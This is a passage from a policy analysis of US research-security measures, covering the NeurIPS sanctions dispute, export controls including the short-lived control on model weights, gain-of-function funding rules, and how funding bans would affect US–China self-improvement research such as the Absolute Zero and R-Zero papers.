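IEEE faced a similar dispute in 2019, when it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The concern was the reverse of the one at NeurIPS. Reviewers see unpublished manuscripts, so a cautious lawyer might regard sending one to a Huawei employee as a transfer of technology to the company.

CCF protested then too, and IEEE reversed its decision. The Star credits strong opposition from Chinese academics, while *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* credits the Commerce Department's clarification that its export rules did not stop Huawei employees from reviewing. The accounts are compatible, since the protests gave IEEE a reason to seek an answer and the department's answer made it safe to reverse the decision.

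| Dispute | Rules behind it | Whom the publisher restricted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, 2003–04 | Treasury sanctions on whole countries | Authors living in countries such as Iran and Cuba | The Treasury ruled that IEEE's process was exempt |
| IEEE, 2019 | The Commerce Department's Entity List | Reviewers employed by Huawei | The Commerce Department clarified its rules |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | The Treasury's SDN list, plus other lists included by mistake | Authors at any institution found by the search tool | NeurIPS narrowed its own rule |

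NeurIPS authors have weaker protection than IEEE's reviewers got in 2019, because the Treasury has not ruled on conference papers from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). The NeurIPS Foundation could return to a broader rule if its lawyers became more cautious.

### After the apology

The Wire China found in April that CAST was still refusing to recognise papers from the 2026 conference, even though NeurIPS had relented. One Chinese scientist, a former area chair (a senior volunteer who oversees reviewers), said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because their co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different priorities.

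The original US restriction lasted four days, but weeks later the Chinese response to it was still affecting the choice of conference for joint papers, even under the corrected rule. The American author still wants a NeurIPS paper, but the Chinese author may get less credit for one at home, so they have a reason to choose another conference.

CAST's measure was narrower than some accounts suggest. The statement Zhan reports covers only applications for CAST's own projects and does not mention university promotions or other funders, although *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says the measure directly affects tenure reviews, grant applications and institutional rankings. CAST also promised to recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese national society had assessed it. Ambitious researchers could reasonably decide that a NeurIPS paper was still worth having.

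CCF had threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue if the organisers did not correct the rule, but it does not seem to have removed the conference. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议*, an undated staff page with deadlines for 2026, still lists NeurIPS in CCF's top rank. This is weak evidence, because staff may not have updated the page.

CCF's disapproval may also have less effect on authors than it appears. The society had downgraded IJCAI, an older general AI conference, but Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to its 2026 meeting, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems kept many from attending. A call for a boycott is stronger than a lower ranking, so NeurIPS could have fared worse.

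The 2026 meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Nobody seems to have published a count of its Chinese or US–China papers yet. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, so Chinese institutions did not withdraw completely. Any fall in Chinese papers may not be due to the dispute, because Chinese authors could have moved to other conferences for unrelated reasons. It would be useful to compare the numbers with those at ICML and ICLR, which did not face the boycott.

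Meanwhile, The Wire China reports that national bodies including CAST have asked organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive. If the events do become more competitive, American researchers may have fewer occasions to meet Chinese colleagues, whatever NeurIPS does with its rule.

### How much leverage Chinese researchers had

China leads the United States at NeurIPS in authors as well as papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which draws on author and affiliation data, counts 12,046 authors for China, 9,058 for the United States and 1,120 for South Korea, which ranks third. Without China, the conference could hardly claim to represent the field, whereas losing authors from most other countries would change it little.

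*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives mainland institutions a much lower share of accepted papers, 12 to 15 percent. That is almost certainly too low, because it would mean at most about 800 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, and those would need to average 15 authors in China each to reach Paper Copilot's total. At ICLR in April 2026, Chinese institutions made up about 40 percent of author affiliations on ordinary papers, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026).

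Chinese researchers may have mattered more to NeurIPS in March as reviewers than as authors. The conference had more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers in 2025, for 21,575 submissions. It does not publish their nationalities, but if, hypothetically, a third worked in China and all of them refused to review, everyone else's workload would rise by half, assuming the number of submissions stayed the same. If Chinese authors also withheld a third of all submissions, the workload would not change but the conference would shrink. The organisers had to recruit reviewers before the submission deadline in early May, so the refusals affected them before they could know how many papers they would lose.

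Chinese institutions have no comparable influence inside the foundation. In 2025 its public list of board members included people from Apple, Google, Meta and Stanford, but nobody from a mainland Chinese institution. Researchers in China could therefore apply the most pressure by refusing to take part.

The boycott changed only the part of the rule that the foundation was free to change. Accepting papers from Huawei was legal and had no downside. NeurIPS kept the SDN ban, which it could not have dropped without taking a legal risk on behalf of sanctioned bodies. A similar boycott would put much less pressure on prosecutors and federal funders, who do not depend on Chinese volunteers.

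Some critics of the rule wanted the foundation to leave the United States. Holding the main meeting in Sydney makes no difference, because sanctions law applies to the organisation wherever it meets. A foundation incorporated in Switzerland would avoid some of these obligations, but its American reviewers and area chairs would still be US persons. They would have to decide for themselves whether reviewing a paper submitted by an SDN was a prohibited service.

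## Export controls and gain-of-function rules, which restrict by subject matter

Export controls depend first on what someone is transferring, and then on the destination and recipient. The federal rules on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a disease agent more dangerous, also depend first on the kind of work. Rules based on subject matter are unusual in research security. Under US sanctions, for example, a paper's subject makes no difference if its author works for a sanctioned institution. The Congressional Research Service lists closer scrutiny of particular fields, such as quantum research, as an option for Congress.

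### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's export regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which here means know-how. Under the deemed export rule, showing a controlled design to a Chinese citizen in Chicago counts as sending it to China. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that a "release" can happen when a foreign person inspects an item, or through a conversation or written exchange, so a brief discussion at a whiteboard could be enough.

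According to Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees. A Chinese professor with a green card can therefore see material that a Chinese doctoral student on a visa may not.

Whether a release requires a licence depends on how the regulations classify the technology, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Plenty of ordinary technical knowledge needs no licence for China.

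### What publication exempts

Two exemptions remove most academic machine learning from the regulations. One, section 734.8, exempts technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Its definition of fundamental research, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, resembles the 1985 directive's but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

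The definition of fundamental research does not depend on who paid for the work, so a paper from Google can qualify as easily as one from Stanford. Under the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental even if no journal accepts it.

Research results stay exempt if a sponsor reviews the paper before publication only to check for confidential information it supplied, or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. If the sponsor can veto publication, the results lose the exemption until that restriction ends. The exemption covers only the results. If a company lends a university controlled software for a project, the software stays controlled even though the resulting paper is exempt.

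Section 734.7 exempts published information and drafts. In the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, authors can send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, as long as they intend to make it public if it is accepted. An American professor can therefore email such a draft to a co-author in Beijing without a licence.

Suppose a company in California finds a cheaper way to train language models.

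1. The company keeps the method secret, which makes it subject to the regulations. No entry on the Commerce Department's control list seems to cover ordinary training methods, so the company could probably explain it to a Chinese engineer on its own staff. It would need a licence to explain it to Huawei, because Huawei's Entity List entry covers everything that is subject to the regulations.
2. The company decides to publish and sends a draft to a co-author at Huawei. The draft is exempt.
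3. The company posts the paper. Anyone, including Huawei, can now read and use the method without a licence.
4. The company holds back the settings that made the method work at large scale. Those remain controlled, and passing them to Huawei would still require a licence.

A researcher can therefore lawfully avoid the controls by publishing. A university group gives up almost nothing by doing this, since it wanted to publish anyway, but a company may lose its lead over competitors.

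On a strict reading, the exemption does not cover the failed runs and tuning tricks that co-authors share but do not plan to publish. This would be difficult to enforce because conversations between co-authors usually leave no record of which parts were meant for publication.

The bureau also cites the research exemption as its reason for not requiring a licence for fundamental research with a body on the Entity List. Science and Technology Daily concludes that the list provides no legal basis for banning joint papers. That is correct about export law, but the conditions the NSF attaches to its grants still apply.

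### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a short-lived export control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models. It was the first US export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

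The bureau chose weights because the other parts of a model are harder to keep from a competitor. It noted that developers often publish architectures and supporting code, and that outsiders can reverse-engineer many of the remaining parts. Training the weights takes a large cluster of chips, but a thief can copy stolen weights anywhere in moments.

The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' publications. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days to reach the threshold, which is far more computing than any ordinary university project uses.

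Exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, though the bureau made an exception for companies based in 18 allied and partner countries and territories. The bureau placed no new restriction on foreign customers using a model through an app or a programming interface.

The bureau exempted openly published weights, which it called its general practice. A company could therefore publish a model trained with 10^27 operations for anyone to download, but would need a licence to send the same file privately to one laboratory in India. The exemption makes more sense as part of an effort to stop theft and diversion of models that their owners already want to protect, which is how the bureau described the problem, than as part of an effort to keep powerful models away from China.

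No exporter ever had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Those objections were mainly to the rule's worldwide licensing of chips, so they are little evidence of whether controlling model weights was a good idea.

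The control stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed 4E091 and most of the January 2025 framework, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The rule does not replace 4E091 with another control on weights. Unpublished weights presumably now have the same status as the secret training method, which is subject to the regulations but can go to most recipients without a licence.

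The November rule deals mainly with foreign access to chips. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that exporters could not have shipped to them in China. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

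"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that level. A student in Shanghai who borrows eight chips for a joint paper would be far below it. The threshold applies regardless of what the chips compute, so a Chinese company training a weather model faces the same limit as one training a language model.

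### Bernstein and the encryption cases

Congress or the Commerce Department could try to extend export controls to published AI research by requiring a licence to publish it. The government required licences to publish encryption software until the 1990s, and the resulting lawsuits are the closest precedents for such a rule.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department, which classed strong encryption as a munition at the time, told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995.

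Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as musicians use a score. Patel then held that the licensing scheme for encryption was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and allow them only with strict safeguards, such as short deadlines and prompt court review. The encryption rules lacked these safeguards. Patel reached the same result in 1997, after President Clinton had moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department.

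In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed by two votes to one. The majority did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the version of a program that machines run.

The court withdrew that decision less than five months later, in September, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post most encryption source code online if they notified the government. The rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the disputed provisions against Bernstein.

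Other courts reached different answers. Philip Karn, an engineer, had permission to export a book with encryption code printed in it but not a disk with the same code. A judge in Washington upheld that distinction in 1996, and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

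In a 2001 copyright case, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did.

The encryption cases therefore settled less than people often claim. In appeals decisions still in force, two courts have accepted that code can be speech, but none has held that requiring a licence to publish code is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court never heard these cases. A new licensing scheme with short deadlines and quick access to a judge would also avoid some of the faults Patel found.

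An ordinary machine learning paper has a stronger claim to protection than Snuffle did because it is mostly prose and equations. Model weights have a weaker claim because they are billions of numbers that no one reads to learn an idea. In that respect they are more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion. The Commerce Department exempted published weights in 2025, so it did not have to defend a licence requirement for publishing them.

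The cases also concerned people who wanted to speak to the public, so they offer little help to a company that wants to pass a secret method to Huawei, or to a professor whose funder refuses to pay for a project. Encryption is still a partial exception to the freedom to publish, because under the 2018 text of section 734.7, published encryption software stays subject to the regulations unless it meets extra conditions.

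### How the government defined dangerous gain-of-function research

In biology, the government has mostly restricted research through funding instead of licences. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before a stricter oversight policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The order directed the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also called for immediately ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China, and suspended potentially dangerous work elsewhere until new rules were ready.

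The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was due in early September 2025 and came out nearly 11 months late, on 28 July 2026. It applies a two-part test. First, the research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, which broadly concern agents that become more harmful, spread more easily or resist vaccines and treatments. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

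Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens. A list is easy to check but misses any organism its writers did not think of. The new test can cover those organisms, but researchers have to predict the results of an experiment to know whether it is allowed.

| Kind of life sciences research | Federal funding |
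|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited everywhere |
| Potential gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent federal review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research |
| Research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by a listed institution or individual | Prohibited |
| Other potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

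The first two rows are hard to tell apart. Research is "potential" if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", and dangerous if the risk is "substantial". The policy gives no numbers for either. A lead researcher who suspects that a project has moved into the dangerous category must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise the problem can lose existing funding and up to five years' eligibility for federal life sciences money.

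SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and these could gradually make it clearer which projects count as dangerous. Until then, a cautious university will probably treat borderline projects as dangerous.

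The main objection to the ban itself is that it could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) attributes this view to infectious disease and biosafety experts. Reason (2025) reports that when Trump signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and could cause one through an accident.

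The policy leaves this dispute unresolved. It allows work on vaccines and other countermeasures, and according to a footnote, readers should weigh the benefits of this work against its dangers. Yet the opening section describes research that nobody should undertake "in any circumstance". The outcome will depend on which of these passages reviewers give more weight.

### How the NIH applied the order

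The NIH issued two notices before the replacement policy came out. The first followed the order by two days, and the second, on terminating or suspending dangerous gain-of-function research, was issued on 18 June 2025. Both appear in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's companion notice to the July policy.

Critics of gain-of-function research thought the NIH was doing too little. Reason wrote in September 2025 that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky virus research. Scientists whose projects the agency had flagged complained that it was doing too much. According to Cobb, their work remains suspended until agencies finish their guidance and set up the review process, so some projects may have been on hold for about 17 months.

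The deadline for the guidance is unclear. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it, until mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The order relied on a definition that needed more work, and researchers remained subject to the suspension while officials refined it.

### Chinese partners and computational research

The third row of the table covers all life sciences research in a country of concern, including harmless work such as a study of rice yields. Officials justified the policy by the danger of particular experiments, but it also bans research based on location and partner.

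Four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of State, were to publish a list of "entities of concern" by mid-November. The rule applies to listed people and institutions only when they work outside the United States, so a Chinese scientist employed at a Boston laboratory can still take part.

The policy is less clear about joint papers. If an American team does its share of a project in Ohio on a federal grant, and a partner in Wuhan does the rest with Chinese funding, the grant pays for no work in China. The policy also does not, in its own words, "prohibit international collaboration". But it bars funding for research "involving" entities of concern, and Cobb understands it to prohibit any collaboration with them on covered research. Applicants must name foreign collaborators who contribute substantively, even if they are unpaid, so the agency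 will at least know about most partners before it decides.

The policy covers machine learning researchers because its definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. Purely computational work is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Two American groups could use federal money to build a model that designs proteins, but the government could not fund the project if a listed institute in Shanghai replaced one of them, although the model and its risks would be the same.

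The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI more generally. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI outright in hazardous biology. If someone plans an experiment with a computer model and then proposes to create the organism, the ordinary rules apply to that proposal.

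### Privately funded biology

The order and the policy cannot stop a company from doing dangerous gain-of-function research with its own money. According to a footnote in the policy, ending all such work by American organisations would require a statute. The policy assigns a working group to look at the options.

Officials have instead used federal grants to influence other research at the same institutions. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences projects against the definitions, including those funded by a foundation or a company. Each year it must report any potential or dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder. The policy "strongly encourages" it to have plans for stopping dangerous work.

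A company with no federal funding has no duty to report. The policy encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". That may worry a vaccine maker that hopes to sell to the government, but it is unlikely to worry a start-up that relies on venture capital.

The policy has strong penalties for organisations that take the money. Every award must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an organisation under the False Claims Act if it falsely certifies compliance. The government may also hold an employer responsible for a violation by one of its researchers.

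The same gap appears in the rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which a laboratory could use to build a dangerous organism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers the screening system for federally funded science workable but notes that only Congress can extend it to everyone else. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

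## Whether these measures would reach joint self-improvement research

None of the research security measures in force or planned mentions self-improvement research. Whether one of them affects a joint project in that field depends on who pays for it, who employs the researchers and whether they publish. The effects differ widely across two papers from 2025 and two situations inside companies. The papers are older than the NSF's and OMB's plans, so the question is what would happen if the same people started the same work today.

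### Two papers in which models write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on short programs that it wrote itself. The model has to work out a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. It gets nothing for a problem it always or never solves. Otherwise it gets one minus its success rate, so a problem it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. After this training, which used no problems written by people, a model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

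Seven of the eleven authors were at Tsinghua University, two were at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and two were at Pennsylvania State University, so the paper is a US–China paper by any definition. A compliance officer searching the lists by name could easily confuse BIGAI with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's basic reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If five of the ten agree, the reward is 1; if three agree, it is 0.6. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven answers agreed.

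R-Zero is a borderline case of US–China authorship. Eight of its nine authors list Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle as an affiliation, and three of those eight also list an American university (Washington University in St. Louis, Maryland or Texas at Dallas). The ninth lists only Washington University. Every address is American, so a count by location would treat the paper as purely American, although a Chinese company employed most of the team. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing is the reverse case. R-Zero is a good test because some of the measures depend on the employer, and Tencent is on the Section 1260H list.

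Both projects count as self-improvement research, but people still designed the training method, chose the starting model and decided when to stop. The models generated the problems and, in R-Zero, also graded the answers. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics benchmarks from about 43 to 49 over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The model's majority answers had become less reliable as the questions got harder, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also contributed to the decline.

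Neither paper has a funding acknowledgement between its conclusion and its references. A federal grant may still have paid a student's stipend or part of a professor's salary, and the results below depend on whether one did.

### Two situations inside companies

Suppose an American AI company lets its models propose, run and judge training experiments. It keeps the results secret and takes no federal research grants. One engineer on the project is a Chinese citizen with a work visa. Because the engineer's affiliation is American, a paper written with colleagues at the company would not count as US–China co-authorship.

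The table shows what would trigger each measure and what would probably happen to the work.

| Measure | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Company's secret research | Chinese engineer at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for false statements | Only if a Penn State author lied about Chinese ties; the project loses an author | Only if a university author lied to a funder about Tencent; the project loses an author | No; the company fills in no grant forms | No; the engineer fills in no grant forms |
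| Disclosure and talent-programme rules | Only if a Penn State author with a Chinese post seeks a grant; the work normally continues | A lead researcher seeking a grant must report a Tencent post; the work normally continues | No; no grant | No; no grant |
| Pentagon funding ban | No; the Section 1286 list names neither Tsinghua as a whole nor BIGAI | Possibly, if Pentagon money pays, because Tencent is on the Section 1260H list; the work moves to other money | No; no grant | No; no grant |
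| NSF's planned ban | No, unless one of its 12 lists names Tsinghua or BIGAI | Yes, if an NSF grant pays or a lead researcher on one takes Tencent support; the work moves or loses an author | No; no grant | No; no grant |
| OMB's proposed rule | Yes, if federal money pays, because Tsinghua is a state university; the work moves or loses two authors | Unclear, because Tencent is a private company | No; no grant | No; no grant |
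| NeurIPS sanctions rule | Only if the Treasury sanctions an author's employer; the paper moves to another venue | Only if the Treasury sanctions Tencent; the paper moves to another venue | No; the company submits nothing | No; the rule depends on employer, not nationality |
| Export controls | No; the authors publish their results | No; the authors publish their results | Only if the company passes on methods that need a licence; the research continues | Only if the methods need a licence for China; the engineer moves to other work |
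| Gain-of-function policy | No; not life sciences | No; not life sciences | No; not life sciences | No; not life sciences |

If nobody involved held a federal grant, none of these measures would stop any of the four, and the company could continue as before.

If R-Zero and Absolute Zero had federal funding, the NSF's and OMB's plans would affect them differently. The NSF's ban would apply to R-Zero, which a team in the United States wrote, but probably not to Absolute Zero, whose authors were mostly in Beijing. OMB's rule would clearly apply to Absolute Zero, but whether it applied to R-Zero would depend on how agencies classify Tencent. It is hard to see why a policy about self-improvement research would treat the two papers differently.

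An American professor with a Pentagon grant could repeat the Absolute Zero research with the same partners, because the only part of Tsinghua that the Department of War lists is the Center for International Security and Strategy. Repeating it with Shanghai Jiao Tong University would risk the grant, even if the model, code and result were identical.

Absolute Zero would probably have been finished without its American authors, since nine of the eleven authors were in Beijing, including the first author and both corresponding authors. R-Zero might have been finished too, because Tencent could have completed it with its own staff. The three people who listed both Tencent and a university as affiliations were presumably interns. Under the NSF's plan, doctoral students could usually keep such internships, but a professor with an NSF grant on the same subject could not use the grant to write the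 paper with them.

The Chinese engineer's nationality matters only under export law, and a green card would remove the issue. Ordinary training methods do not seem to need an export licence for China anyway. In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress also told agencies not to target researchers by national origin, so a research security rule aimed at people like this engineer would face a legal obstacle as well as a practical one.

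The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft June amendment to the House's annual defence bill, would extend the ban on listed partners to every federal agency. It shares its core wording with Senator Banks's Senate bill. It defines collaboration to include both co-authorship and shared software, and it covers 14 named lists plus any similar list that the president or certain cabinet members designate.

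The amendment would clearly cover R-Zero if federal money had supported it, because Tencent is on one of the 14 lists. It would not cover Absolute Zero unless Tsinghua or BIGAI appeared on one. It exempts co-authorship of papers from collaborations with at least 25 authors or ten institutions. That exemption makes sense for particle physics and large medical studies, but a small team could lose its funding for work that a much larger one could do freely. R-Zero has nine authors and four institutions, well below both thresholds.

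Another exemption allows researchers to download and analyse anything that is lawfully public. The experiments in both papers started from Qwen models made by Alibaba, which is on the Section 1260H list. A federally funded group could therefore use the published code to repeat either experiment on a Chinese company's model, and would breach the rule only if it worked with someone at the company.

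### How many papers a funding ban could affect

A simple multiplication gives a rough idea of how much published research a ban on listed partners could reach:

papers affected = joint papers × share with federal money × share of those with a listed partner

WIRED counted 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025. No source gives the share that had federal support, so the figures for it below are assumptions.

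Reports by the House Select Committee on the CCP give a rough idea of the last share. The committee found that about half of the joint papers with Pentagon or Energy Department support involved a Chinese institution with defence links. Some of these institutions are on a restricted list, but not necessarily all. The figure is at least relevant here because it covers joint papers that already had federal support.

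| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers at NeurIPS 2025 (WIRED) | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| Share with federal money | 15% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Share of those with a listed partner | 20% (assumed) | 50% (House committee, as a proxy) | 60% (assumed) |
| Papers affected | 4 | 21 | 42 |
| Share of all 5,290 accepted papers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The middle estimate may be too high, because Tsinghua and Peking publish the most NeurIPS papers in China and neither university as a whole is on the Section 1286 list. If the NSF's plan did cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, as described in the report quoted by SEJ, the last share would be close to 100 percent and the middle estimate would rise to 42 papers. OMB's rule would affect about 38 papers, assuming that 90 percent of the federally funded papers had a co-author at a Chinese state institution.

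These figures cover every subject at the conference. If one joint paper in twenty concerned self-improvement, the middle estimate would include about one such paper a year. Some affected teams would switch to private funding or change partners, so the number of papers that never appear would be even lower.

The multiplication leaves out everything that companies don't publish. Nobody seems to have measured how much self-improvement research happens at companies that take no grants, and measuring it would be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, lists metrics for recursive self-improvement among the tools that "do not yet exist". R-Zero, which was published, also came mainly from a company.

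This estimate assumes that half of all self-improvement research is public, which is deliberately generous. If joint papers make up 2.7 percent of that half, as they do of NeurIPS, and the middle shares above apply, the ban would affect 0.5 × 0.027 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.2 percent of the field. The exact figure means little, but no plausible inputs make it large. Even if federal money supported every joint paper and every partner were on a list, the figure would be 1.4 percent.

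### Whether funding conditions could still help

Supporters of funding conditions can fairly object that this calculation counts only papers a rule formally covers. Researchers also infer the government's attitude from a rule and respond to that. The University of Illinois advised "extreme caution" about much more than the Pentagon had banned, and life scientists whom the NIH never investigated became reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners. Nazak Nikakhtar, the former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the Pentagon's lists are part of a "name and shame" strategy, which signals risk while imposing narrower duties than the Entity List. On this view, a ban that covers 21 papers might discourage several times as many.

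Funding conditions might also slow the transfer of unpublished skill, such as knowing which reward settings make a self-training model repeat itself and how early the signs of a failing run appear. A Chinese group that could only read the paper would have to learn this for itself. If the aim is to preserve an American lead of a few months, even a modest delay could help.

Universities can also act on such conditions quickly. The Pentagon gave 30 institutions two weeks to review their foreign ties, and it later praised Penn State, which had two researchers on the Absolute Zero paper, for acting quickly. The NSF's and OMB's plans are weaker examples because neither is in force yet. Congress would need much longer to write a law on self-improvement research.

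The objection about signals seems correct but incomplete, because researchers learn from these rules which partners to avoid, not which research to avoid. A professor who avoids listed universities could still start a self-training project with Tsinghua, and one who avoids China altogether could run the same project with a partner in Singapore or without a partner. The rules may therefore have a large deterrent effect without reducing self-improvement research much.

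The argument about skill is stronger in general than for these two papers. Zhao and colleagues released their code, models and training logs, and described several failed attempts. Huang and colleagues published their code and detailed training settings. The teams surely had some practical judgement that they didn't publish, but other researchers managed without it. The R-Zero team, which shared no authors with Absolute Zero, was comparing its results with that method three months after the paper appeared.

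Others soon built on R-Zero in turn. In January, five months after R-Zero appeared, *Dr. Zero* (2026) adapted the idea of one model setting questions for another to agents that search for information. By October, *LongZero* (2026) was applying the general approach to reasoning over long documents, and it cited extensions to games and agents. Once the papers were public, a funding condition on the original teams would not have prevented any of this.

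Conferences would also have been a poor place to intervene, because the work was already public by then. *Absolute Zero* appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, months after anyone could download it, and Huang and colleagues presented R-Zero at ICLR in 2026, also long after its release.

It is also unclear which country was learning more. Tsinghua led Absolute Zero, and the two Penn State authors presumably learned a good deal from their colleagues in Beijing, which is the reverse of the usual worry that American skill flows to China. Without the Penn State authors, the paper would probably still have appeared, written wholly in China, and American researchers would have learned about the method only when everyone else did. For R-Zero, a ban would mostly have affected American universities whose students were gaining experience at a company's expense.

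Funding conditions seem a reasonable way to keep federal money out of projects with weapons institutes, but a poor way to control self-improvement research. They would be more relevant if a funder based them on the subject of the research. An agency could copy the new life sciences policy and require universities that take its money to report all their self-improvement research, including privately funded work. Such a rule would cover the American university researchers on both papers, whoever their partners were, but not the company. It would also need a workable definition of self-improvement research.

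### The cost to joint safety research

Americans and Chinese also work together on the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control over systems that improve themselves. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li that was a runner-up in an annual contest, argues that this research has intensified while cooperation between the governments has collapsed. Its main examples are:

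- an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has met 12 times since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms;
- the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on five "red lines", including a ban on AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously;
- the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries signed in 2025.

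Li gives three reasons this work has survived: both countries face the same technical risks, no mature international body exists to assess them, and close personal networks hold the field together. Such work can also do without government money. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings dialogue, so rules that cover only federal money would not affect it directly.

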